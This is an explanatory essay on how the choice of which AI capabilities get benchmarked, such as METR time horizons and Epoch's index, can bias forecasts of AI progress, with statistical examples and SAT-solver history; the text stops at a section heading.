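# Selection effects in which AI capabilities get tracked and forecast

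## What gets tracked, and why the choice matters

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same tasks and plotting their scores against release dates. They do this for some kinds of task, such as programming and competition mathematics, but not for many others. Forecasts about AI in general, including when it will become dangerous, therefore rely on the few kinds of task that researchers track. This can create a selection effect, which is a difference between a sample and its population caused by how the sample was chosen. If people tend to choose the kinds of task on which AI improves quickly, forecasts based on them may predict faster progress than occurs, depending on what the forecaster wants to know.

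One such forecast, from a small group called the AI Futures Project that publishes dated predictions, estimates when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The group fears what comes after the Automated Coder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI that outdoes human researchers, and that a misaligned one improving its own successors would leave humanity in a very bad position.

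In its original model, the group forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive from a rising curve of AI performance on software tasks. They picked the performance level that would correspond to the milestone, then estimated how much computing power and algorithmic progress it would take to get there. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method serviceable but say it has a huge weakness: it is unclear what level corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite level does. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Their median forecasts ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

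Changing the tasks used to produce the curve can change a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The reasons it lists include newer AI systems, revised judgments and a change to the set of tasks by the organisation that produces the curve.

### How the two main curves are built

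That organisation is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length. AI systems then tried every task about eight times, and for each system the researchers fitted the curve

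p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) fall linearly as log t grows, and equal zero, meaning a 50% chance of success, when t equals h.

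Regressing log h on release date gives the horizon's doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at 207 days for systems released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and o3's was 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extend METR's measurements to current systems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

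The straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty for AI systems is an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the horizon can double at a steady rate without steady progress in anything else.

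The other curve that forecasters lean on is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It merges many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems, and most of them wear out quickly through saturation: leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by giving each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, with

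expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores. Because many systems took several benchmarks, easy old tests and hard new ones can be placed on the same scale. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. By mid-2026, the live index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

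Ho and colleagues use a single number to measure what a system can do, for simplicity, though they concede that no single number captures it. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one, which they treat as weak evidence that the models' developer had optimised more for code.

The two curves agree well. A linear map from C to the logarithm of the time horizon gave an R² of 0.85. This is some reason to trust that both reflect whatever such tests measure, but it is no evidence about kinds of tasks that neither includes.

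### From a conceivable capability to a forecast

A capability domain is a kind of task, such as driving, on which AI performance could be measured over time. The tracked set consists of the domains that have repeated public measurements. A domain got into this set because particular people thought of it, found a way to score it, built the test, maintained it and published the results, and because a forecaster then used those results. It could have dropped out at any of these steps. A survey statistician who wanted to study progress across all domains would instead start with a sampling frame, a list that stands in for the population, and draw a sample from it.

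GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that became a standard yardstick for language systems, began with an informal survey of its creators' colleagues, which produced 30 proposals. Its creators cut these to eight or nine, largely because of licences, awkward formats and "insufficient headroom", meaning that systems already did too well. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) calls such collections "samples of convenience". The paper, which predates both of the curves above, argues that the field had let a few benchmarks, chiefly GLUE and the image-labelling set ImageNet, stand in for general ability. In 2021, for example, Microsoft greeted an above-human score on GLUE's successor as a milestone toward general AI. The paper also argues that adding tasks does not fix the problem, since a bigger arbitrary collection is still arbitrary.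 By that reasoning Epoch's index has the same defect, although its close fit to METR's time horizons suggests that the pooled number carries information beyond the particular tests in it.

Scoring requirements also limit which capabilities get tracked. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Epoch AI's notes on the index ask for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Epoch leaves out benchmarks that rank systems by Elo rating, as in chess, because the index's formula needs a score between 0 and 1. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring by itself biases benchmarks toward cut-and-dried tasks and away from messy real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than economically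 valuable labour. However, METR's November update included work that its own staff judged, such as designing new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Timing people on tasks is also expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Timing two people on each of forty 40-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than that whole effort, so the long tasks that matter most for current systems are also the most expensive to time. Benchmark builders also often choose tasks because current models fail them, as with HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam.

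The work of maintaining a benchmark is less visible. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI systems that had horizons on the old one (METR, 2026). The others were no longer publicly available, would have needed substantial changes to the software around them, or had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. By May, METR was marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the new suite too. Estimates become very imprecise when a suite is nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

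Companies partly control what gets published. METR spent part of October 2026 inside Anthropic, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, and five days later they were the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecast. The public could see the forecast and the conclusions behind it, but not most of that evidence. Developers may also cherry-pick ordinary benchmark scores, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

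Forecasters make the final selection when they choose which measures to extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group has since broadened its inputs. Its November forecast also extrapolated staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks it has automated, and the gain in research speed per point of Epoch's index. These extrapolations gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. All of these measures are about AI research, and the forecast could use them because someone had chosen to record them.

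### Level, rate and cause

People who say that benchmarks make AI look better than it is may be making any of three claims. The first is that AI systems start at a higher level in tracked domains than elsewhere. The second is that they improve faster there. The third is that tracking itself speeds up their improvement, because developers work on what is measured (the targeting effect). Evidence for one of these claims is often offered as if it established all three.

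A difference in level between tracked and untracked domains shifts a forecast by a fixed time, while a difference in growth rate causes an error that increases over time. Suppose AI's time horizon in an untracked domain is one-eighth as long as in a tracked one, and both double every seven months. The untracked domain is three doublings behind, so it always lags by 21 months. Now suppose both horizons start at one hour, but the untracked one doubles every fourteen months. The tracked horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) after about four years and four months, and the untracked one takes twice as long.

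There is decent evidence for a difference in level of performance. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of equal length, AI systems did worse on the "messier" ones, those with features such as a changing environment or limited resources. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. The same sources provide evidence against a difference in the rate of improvement. Performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidy ones, and METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. But all of this work could be scored, so the comparison doesn't cover work that nobody has managed to score. Naam asserts that there is a gap in level and that it is widening.

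Estimated rates of progress also seem to depend less on method than estimated levels do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

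The claim that measuring a capability speeds its progress is the hardest to isolate from other explanations. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three metrics and noted that all are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted those fields, but the fields are also full of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can easily check. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Easy checking therefore makes a domain easier to both measure and train on, so tracked domains could improve faster even if developers ignored benchmarks. This matters for safety because a new public benchmark for a dangerous capability could make that capability arrive sooner if measurement drives progress, but not if ease of checking explains the whole pattern.

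These selection effects have not made recent forecasts too bullish. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd had all expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were the main exception. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which already seemed much too conservative by early March. This is strong evidence against discounting a measured trend just because it looks steep. It is weaker evidence about unmeasured domains, where nobody can score forecasts.

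### What the forecast is meant to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study or forecast is meant to estimate. Three estimands come up often in this field, and the same set of tracked capabilities can work well for estimating one and poorly for another.

The average rate of AI progress has no meaning until someone specifies which capability domains count and how to weight them, for instance by economic value or by hours of human work. Once those are specified, a sample tilted toward fast domains gives too high an average. The size of the error depends on how much domains differ in speed and how closely the selection of domains follows speed.

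Forecasting when one named capability will arrive doesn't require a representative sample of tasks. METR's focus on software helps in forecasting the Automated Coder, and adding data on driving or nursing would probably make that forecast worse. The weak point is translating a time horizon into a capability. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But they also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. With a seven-month doubling time, choosing between a contractor's month and a maintainer's month moves the date by roughly 16 to 29 months.

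The date of the first dangerous capability is the earliest arrival date among all dangerous capabilities. Leaving a capability off the list makes that date look later if the missing one would have arrived first, and otherwise doesn't change it. If dangerous capabilities were to arrive in 2028, 2030 and 2033 and forecasters tracked only the later two, perfect forecasts would still give 2030. Tracking mostly fast domains distorts the earliest date less than it distorts an average, because fast domains are more likely to cross a threshold early, although a slow domain that starts close to its threshold can cross first. Noise tends to make the forecast too early, because picking the earliest of several uncertain estimates tends to select one that erred in that direction. A longer list of capabilities therefore leaves fewer gaps in coverage, but it also produces more false alarms if the measurements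 are poor.

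## How a skewed selection distorts a measured trend

A trend can mislead even when every measurement is accurate. Researchers may leave out domains where progress is slow, pick domains where past progress was fast partly by luck, discard questions that a system happened to answer, or track a test only while its scores are rising. Simple formulas give the size of each error.

### Leaving domains out

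Coverage error arises when part of the population has no chance of entering the sample. If a forecaster takes the average of the covered domains for the average of all domains, the error is

bias = U × (M_covered − M_uncovered),

where U is the uncovered share of the population and the two Ms are the group means. The true mean is (1 − U) × M_covered + U × M_uncovered, and subtracting that from M_covered leaves the formula.

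In a hypothetical case, researchers track 20% of capability domains. AI's time horizon doubles three times a year in those domains and once a year in the rest, so the true mean is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 doublings a year. A forecaster who averages only the tracked domains gets 3, which is too high by 1.6, the untracked share (0.8) times the difference between the two rates (2). The forecaster would expect ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, within three years and four months. A domain improving at the true mean rate would need just over seven years, and the untracked domains would need ten. Measuring the tracked domains more carefully would not correct this error.

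The error also depends on what the forecaster averages. If all the horizons in the example start out equal, the tracked ones grow 512-fold in three years and the others eightfold. The average horizon grows about 109-fold, or 2.3 doublings a year, because the fast domains contribute most of the average. As an estimate of that rate, the figure of 3 is too high by only 0.7 doublings a year.

In the example, the tracked domains are exactly the fast ones. Real selection is looser, and Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an identity that allows for this:

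error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that someone recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between an item's value and whether anyone recorded it. The identity is exact for any sample, random or not. In the invented example, ρ is 1, the square root is 2 and σ is 0.8, so the error is again 1.6. If ρ were 0.25, the error would be 0.4.

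A small correlation can cause a large error when coverage is low. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With 1% of eligible voters in the data, the square-root term is about 10 and σ is about 0.5, so the error is about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate from about 2.3 million responses was therefore no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 400 people. Nobody knows what fraction of capability domains researchers track. If it is 1%, a correlation of 0.05 distorts the average as much as a correlation of 0.25 would at 20% coverage.

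Survey researchers have occasionally measured coverage error directly. The US National Survey of Family Growth draws its sample partly from lists of homes that field staff make by walking or driving around an area. Eckman and Kreuter (2013), in *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing*, sent different staff to list areas where the survey had already interviewed people. They estimated that this kind of listing misses 13.6% of homes. Because they had interviews from homes that the new lists missed, they could also calculate the resulting bias, which they found in estimates of birth control use, pregnancies and income. They note that researchers usually have no data on the missing cases and often don't know how many there are. AI forecasters are in the same position, and to measure the bias from missing domains they would need a second list of domains,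 compiled without looking at existing benchmarks.

Duplicates can also distort a trend. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* includes cases where one member of the population is listed several times. Five benchmarks of competition mathematics are arguably one domain entered five times. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, under the method behind Epoch's index, a benchmark arbitrarily split in two would get about double the weight.

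Ho and colleagues also refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of its benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the fits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on any handful of benchmarks. But every subset came from the same pool, which they think is probably tilted toward mathematics and reasoning, and resampling that pool can't reveal what is missing from it.

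### Picking domains that have just done well

Forecasters may also choose a domain because AI has recently improved quickly in it. A measured rate is a true rate plus an error, and the domains with the highest measured rates tend to be ones where the error was positive. Later measurements are therefore lower on average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If true rates and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

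expected true rate = μ + (x − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²),

where x is the measured rate, μ is the average true rate across domains, τ is the standard deviation of true rates and s is that of the errors.

Suppose that domains average one doubling a year and that their true rates vary as widely as the measurement errors. A domain measured at two doublings a year then has an expected true rate of 1.5. Projecting the measured rate onto all domains gives an estimate that is too high by one doubling a year. Half of that error is measurement error, which will disappear as new data on the domain come in. The other half is coverage error, which will remain because the domain really is faster than average.

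Regression to the mean shrinks quickly as the record gets longer. If systems come out at a steady pace, doubling the length of the record cuts s² by a factor of eight, because there are twice as many points spread over twice the time. In the example, this raises the expected true rate from 1.5 to 1.89. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year, or a standard error near 0.17. If true rates varied across domains with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), about 90% of that curve's lead over the average domain would be real. Regression to the mean is therefore a minor problem for a record that goes back to 2019, but a serious one for a year-old benchmark with six scores.

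A skewed selection can also lead people to infer a false cause. If a domain becomes popular after a period of fast progress and then appears to slow down, it may only be returning to its usual pace after progress that was fast by chance.

### Keeping the questions that a system failed

*Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* notes that some builders design benchmarks to be hard for the leading systems at the time. One way is to test candidate questions on a current system and keep those it gets wrong. Since AI systems answer with some randomness, wrong answers are partly due to chance.

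In a hypothetical pool of questions, a system has a 20% chance of solving each question in one half and no chance of solving any in the other, so it would average 10% on the whole pool. The benchmark's builder runs the system once and keeps only the questions it fails, which on average are 80% of the solvable ones and all of the impossible ones. Solvable questions then make up 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the benchmark. On a second run, the same system should score 44% of 20%, or about 9%. Its score at launch was zero by construction, so the record shows a gain of about nine points even though the system has not improved.

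More generally, the expected score on the second run is

m − v/(1 − m),

where m is the average chance of success over the original pool and v is the variance of that chance between questions. If all the questions are equally hard, v is zero and the score goes all the way back to m. The builder can reduce the effect by demanding repeated failure. In the example, keeping only questions that the system failed five times brings the later score down to about 5%, and ten times to about 2%.

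An equally good rival system may gain even more. If the questions it can solve are unrelated to the ones the first can solve, it should score the full 10%. The filter then makes the system the builder used look worse than its equals.

The distortion occurs in a single jump at the start of the record and doesn't affect later growth. Analysts can remove it by dropping the first system's score or running that system again. If they don't, a short record can be badly off. For example, if the next year's system truly gained nine points, the record would show a gain of eighteen.

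### Catching a test on the steep part of its curve

Filtering has another effect, which is that the benchmark starts out near the bottom of its scale. Scores typically follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then slow again near the top. Log-odds straighten this curve out. The log-odds of a 10% score are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2; those of a 50% score are zero; and those of a 90% score are +2.2. If ability rises by g log-odds a year, the score p rises at a rate of

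g × p × (1 − p).

A score growing at 2 log-odds a year rises at a rate of 50 percentage points a year when it is at 50%, but only 2 points a year when it is at 1%.

The following table shows two invented tests on which ability rises at exactly that pace.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, score | 10% | 45% | 86% |
| Test A, log-odds | −2.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Test B, score | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |
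| Test B, log-odds | −6.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |

In the first year, A gains 35 points and B gains less than two. People would publish and extrapolate A's result, and they might well give up on B. But B follows the same curve as A, 1.9 years later, so the two differ in level and not in rate. For a dangerous capability, the more worrying mistake is to be reassured by B's slow first year, because B later rises from 12% to 50% in one year.

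Converting scores to log-odds before comparing them solves the problem in principle, but it is harder in practice. If Test A had four answer options per question, guessing alone would give a score of 25%, and a forecaster who ignored this would read the test's first-year gain of 2 log-odds as about 1.1. Wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect system below 100%. Scores near the floor also depend on very few correct answers. If Test B had 400 questions, its starting score would be a single correct answer, and one more lucky answer would look like four months of progress. In Ho and colleagues' data, most systems scored on the flat part of the curve for the newest benchmarks, so the fitted difficulties were very uncertain and probably too high.

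### Whether the scores have units

The conversion also assumes that one log-odds is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, doubts that most benchmark scores can support this kind of arithmetic. A typical benchmark mixes different kinds of tasks, and the builder's choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A 20-point jump on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, might mean that a system got better at mathematics in general, or that it learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems. Lizka would use such scores to rank systems and mark milestones, but not to extrapolate trends. Pooling benchmarks may not help much, because twenty related benchmarks that all show the same trend may amount to about three independent pieces of evidence.

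Lizka makes an exception for measures with natural units, including time horizons, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) does not. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the update was a bigger advance than all progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the update amounted to 1.3 doublings, similar to many other updates. METR's data can't determine which of these is right.

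Epoch's index has a similar weakness because its intervals come from the logistic formula. Ho and colleagues tried replacing that formula's S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Test B in the table improves steadily under the logistic formula but accelerates sharply under the straight line, from under 2 points in the first year to 10 in the second.

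One reader of *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, the copy of Lewis's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that very different measures of AI agree with one another, much as different intelligence tests do. Lewis accepted this as a reason to trust rankings, but not the distances between ranks. Another reader thought that capability has several dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill axes, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so one scale of difficulty can't serve both.

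The argument applies most strongly to claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that their index rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, and METR's horizons may also have started growing faster that year. Lewis suspects a shared artefact, because test builders released many tests of multi-step reasoning around the time developers released systems trained to reason, and the newer tests separate systems more sharply. The detection method is also unreliable, since it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. But Lewis told a reader that the speed-up would probably survive a change of curve, and would shrink only mildly if the index used only tests older than the systems it scored. So the acceleration is probably real, but its size is less certain than the two slopes suggest.

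A scale without natural units can still be good for forecasting. When Ho and colleagues extended the straight line from before September 2024, it only slightly underestimated the following year's index. Such a forecast only needs the line to stay straight on the forecaster's chosen scale. Averaging across domains is more demanding, because a doubling in one domain has to be comparable with a doubling in another.

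### When selection hides progress

Selection can make progress look faster or slower, as research on algorithmic progress shows. Algorithmic progress means that developers need less data or computing power to reach the same performance. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated its pace from existing language models. They related each model's loss (its error in predicting text) to its size, training data and year, and attributed the improvement associated with later years to algorithms.

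Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers decide how much data and computing power to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. Simplified to data alone, the relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε.

L is the loss, D the amount of training data, Y the year, Y₀ the starting year and B a constant. β measures how much extra data helps, and β_year measures how much each year helps. The last term, ε, is how far ahead a developer's algorithms are of the average for that year. Outsiders can't observe ε, so the 2024 analysis left it out. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β.

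If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the analysis attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with good algorithms instead use less data because they need less, estimated progress is too high. Whitfill proves that the bias in estimated progress has the opposite sign to the correlation between ln D and ε, provided that datasets have grown over time, that data and algorithms both help, and that the correlation isn't too strongly negative. In simulations with the real dataset sizes and years, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and as 93% when it was −0.5. However, Whitfill had to assume how much ε varies and warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

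Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 analysis. Taken at face value, this gap means the analysis overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls that estimate a first pass, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

Ho and colleagues later reduced the problem by estimating the effect of computing power within families of Llama models that share a training recipe. They found that the computing power needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, compared with 2.7-fold when they pooled all models. They had expected pooling to give a lower figure because better algorithms and more computing power tend to go together. Estimates from the separate families ranged from fourfold to twentyfold, so the sixfold figure is rough.

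### Telling selection from targeting

Developers also choose which domains to work on, and that choice may depend both on where AI is already improving and on what researchers measure. Write r₁ for the rate at which a domain improves if researchers track it, and r₀ for its rate if they don't. Then

tracked mean − untracked mean = (average of r₁ − r₀ in tracked domains) + (average r₀ in tracked domains − average r₀ in untracked domains).

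The first bracket is the targeting effect and the second is selection. The raw data contain r₁ only for tracked domains and r₀ only for the others, so they give only the sum of the two brackets.

In the first invented example, tracked domains doubled three times a year and the others once. The whole difference could be due to selection, if the tracked domains would have doubled three times anyway, or to targeting, if they would have doubled only once without being tracked. The data and the coverage error of 1.6 would be the same in both cases, so a forecaster who wants only the current average can ignore the question. It matters when the tracked set changes. If researchers start tracking another 20% of domains, the true mean stays at 1.4 under pure selection but rises to 1.8 under pure targeting.

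Regression to the mean can distort a comparison of a domain's rate of progress before and after tracking began. Suppose researchers start tracking a domain because they measured it at two doublings a year, when its true rate was 1.5. If tracking then adds half a doubling a year, the new rate of two matches the earlier measurement, and the comparison shows no effect. Analysts would need to compare the domain with untracked domains whose measured progress was equally fast. A randomised experiment would be better still. Researchers could build tests for many domains, publish a random half, keep the others private, and measure progress on all of them.

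Ho and colleagues tried a version of this with existing data, comparing benchmarks on which leading developers report scores with ones on which they don't. Systems appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference could have been due to chance. Because developers had chosen what to report, even a clear gap would have mixed the effects of targeting and selection. The study also compared levels of capability rather than rates of progress.

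All these designs would miss an effect that spreads to every domain at once. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, by an evaluator who wrote one of METR's tasks, compares the time-horizon trend to Moore's law, a forecast of steady growth in chip density that chipmakers invested to meet. On this view, publishing the trend speeds up AI progress generally, even if no developer trains on the tasks used to measure it. Tracked and untracked domains would then speed up together, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

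### When selection does no harm

Under Meng's identity, the error is zero if researchers record everything, if all domains improve at the same rate, or if the chance of being tracked is unrelated to the rate of improvement. Missing data alone are therefore not enough to cause bias. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey missed 23.8% of people in group quarters, such as college dormitories, in 2006. The Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* says that the survey's estimates could be biased if those people differ from the ones it reached. Similarly, SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, excluded some proposed tasks because of licensing problems. This probably did little harm to estimates of the rate of progress, unless AI improves at a different rate on text with restrictive licences. Excluding tasks on which systems already did well is more likely to have biased those estimates.

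METR found that AI does worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones but improves at a similar rate on both. A sample of only tidy tasks would therefore exaggerate what AI can do now but still give the right rate of improvement.

A forecaster can also detect a change of pace correctly from a skewed sample. If every domain in the first invented example began to improve twice as fast, the tracked mean would go from 3 to 6 doublings a year and the true mean from 1.4 to 2.8. The forecaster would overestimate the rate before and after the change but would be right that it had doubled. If only the tracked domains sped up, as they might after a new training method that works best on verifiable tasks, the forecaster would overestimate the change too.

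## Solver competitions and benchmark problems in operations research

Solvers are programs that search for the answer to a precisely stated mathematical problem. Operations research, the mathematical study of planning, uses them for tasks such as timetabling and production scheduling. Researchers have timed solvers for decades on test problems chosen in several ways, so the records show roughly how much the choice of problems affects measured progress.

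A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of logical conditions and looks for a way to make them all true. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, gives an example with two variables:

- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ or not x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₁ or not x₂

A typical solver first tries making x₁ true. This satisfies the first two conditions but reduces the others to "x₂" and "not x₂", which contradict each other. The solver then goes back and makes x₁ false, which leads to the same contradiction, so the list has no solution. Since n variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values, a solver for large problems has to choose well which variable to try next.

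A mixed-integer programming solver finds the cheapest plan that obeys a set of linear constraints, where some quantities must be whole numbers. A firm might use one to decide which warehouses to open. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule, which makes the problem much easier, and may find that the cheapest plan opens 0.4 of a warehouse. It then splits the problem into two cases, one with that warehouse open and one with it closed, and solves each in the same way. Restoring the whole-number rule can't make a plan cheaper, so the cost found without it is a lower bound for each case. The solver discards any case whose bound is above the cost of a whole-number plan it has already found.

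Running times are easy to record. Anyone who still has an old solver can run it on a new computer to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. SAT researchers have held competitions every year or two since 2002, and integer programming researchers have shared a library of test problems, MIPLIB, since 1992.

### SAT competitions and records compiled afterwards

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used such records to study how fast algorithms improve, as a guide to how fast an AI might improve its own software. The six domains were SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In many of them, the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this estimate "with low confidence".

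Grace warns that the best-known algorithmic problems may be ones with unusually fast (or slow) progress. People who report progress may also have a motive to choose impressive examples. Grace therefore prefers assessments planned before the results were known. This means favouring competitions over retrospective analyses, and problems singled out early over problems selected after some progress. A separate concern is that some kinds of progress are easier to measure than others. For example, a speech recogniser's accuracy in one setting is easier to track than the range of settings in which it works well, and may improve faster.

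The SAT evidence seems to support the warning. Grace writes in the summary that solvers in recent competitions improved by 5–15% a year, while retrospective records showed much faster progress. The detailed tables mostly give higher figures for the competitions. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by 19% a year. For randomly generated problems, solving times fell by 12% or 29% a year, depending on whether Grace used the 25th or the 75th percentile.

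The retrospective records came from João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who picked problems to illustrate fast progress. One problem took 40.66 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.02 seconds in 2001, a drop of about 66% per year. The solving time for another fell from half an hour to a hundredth of a second.

Selection explains only part of this gap, because the two records also cover different years. Marques-Silva later ran solvers dating from 1994 to 2008 on nine problems, and nearly all the progress came before 2003. On three of the harder problems, solving time fell by 6 to 17% a year between a 2003 solver and a 2008 one, though on one of the three another 2003 solver was faster than both. On the four easiest problems, the 2008 solver was slower. So problems chosen afterwards to show progress gave roughly the competition's rate over a more similar period. Selection may also have affected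 the timing, because Marques-Silva could have picked problems whose breakthroughs came in the 1990s.

The rate of improvement in the competition results also depends heavily on which years are compared. Solving times for industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. The organisers used a newer processor in 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference.

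Hardware and scoring widen the gap between the two records. Grace couldn't establish which computers produced Marques-Silva's times. If each year's times came from that year's computers, and computer speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for a factor of about 11 in the 2,000-fold gain on the first problem. The competition averages also leave out problems that no solver finished in one of the two years, so they miss the jump from unsolved to solved, where Marques-Silva's largest gains were.

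Grace's averaging method also makes progress in solver competitions look slower. It divides each problem's later solving time by its earlier one, then takes the mean of these ratios. If one problem goes from one second to ten and another from ten seconds to one, the ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their mean is about 5 even though the changes cancel out. Grace acknowledges that the method understates progress when times vary by chance.

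Even competitions involve some selection. Organisers may keep the problems they expect to stay at a useful level of difficulty, and solvers improved more on harder problems. They improved by 9% a year on problems that first took under a second, compared with 24% on those that first took over 100 seconds. Regression to the mean probably contributes to this difference, since some problems take a long time only by bad luck.

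### How fast integer programming improved

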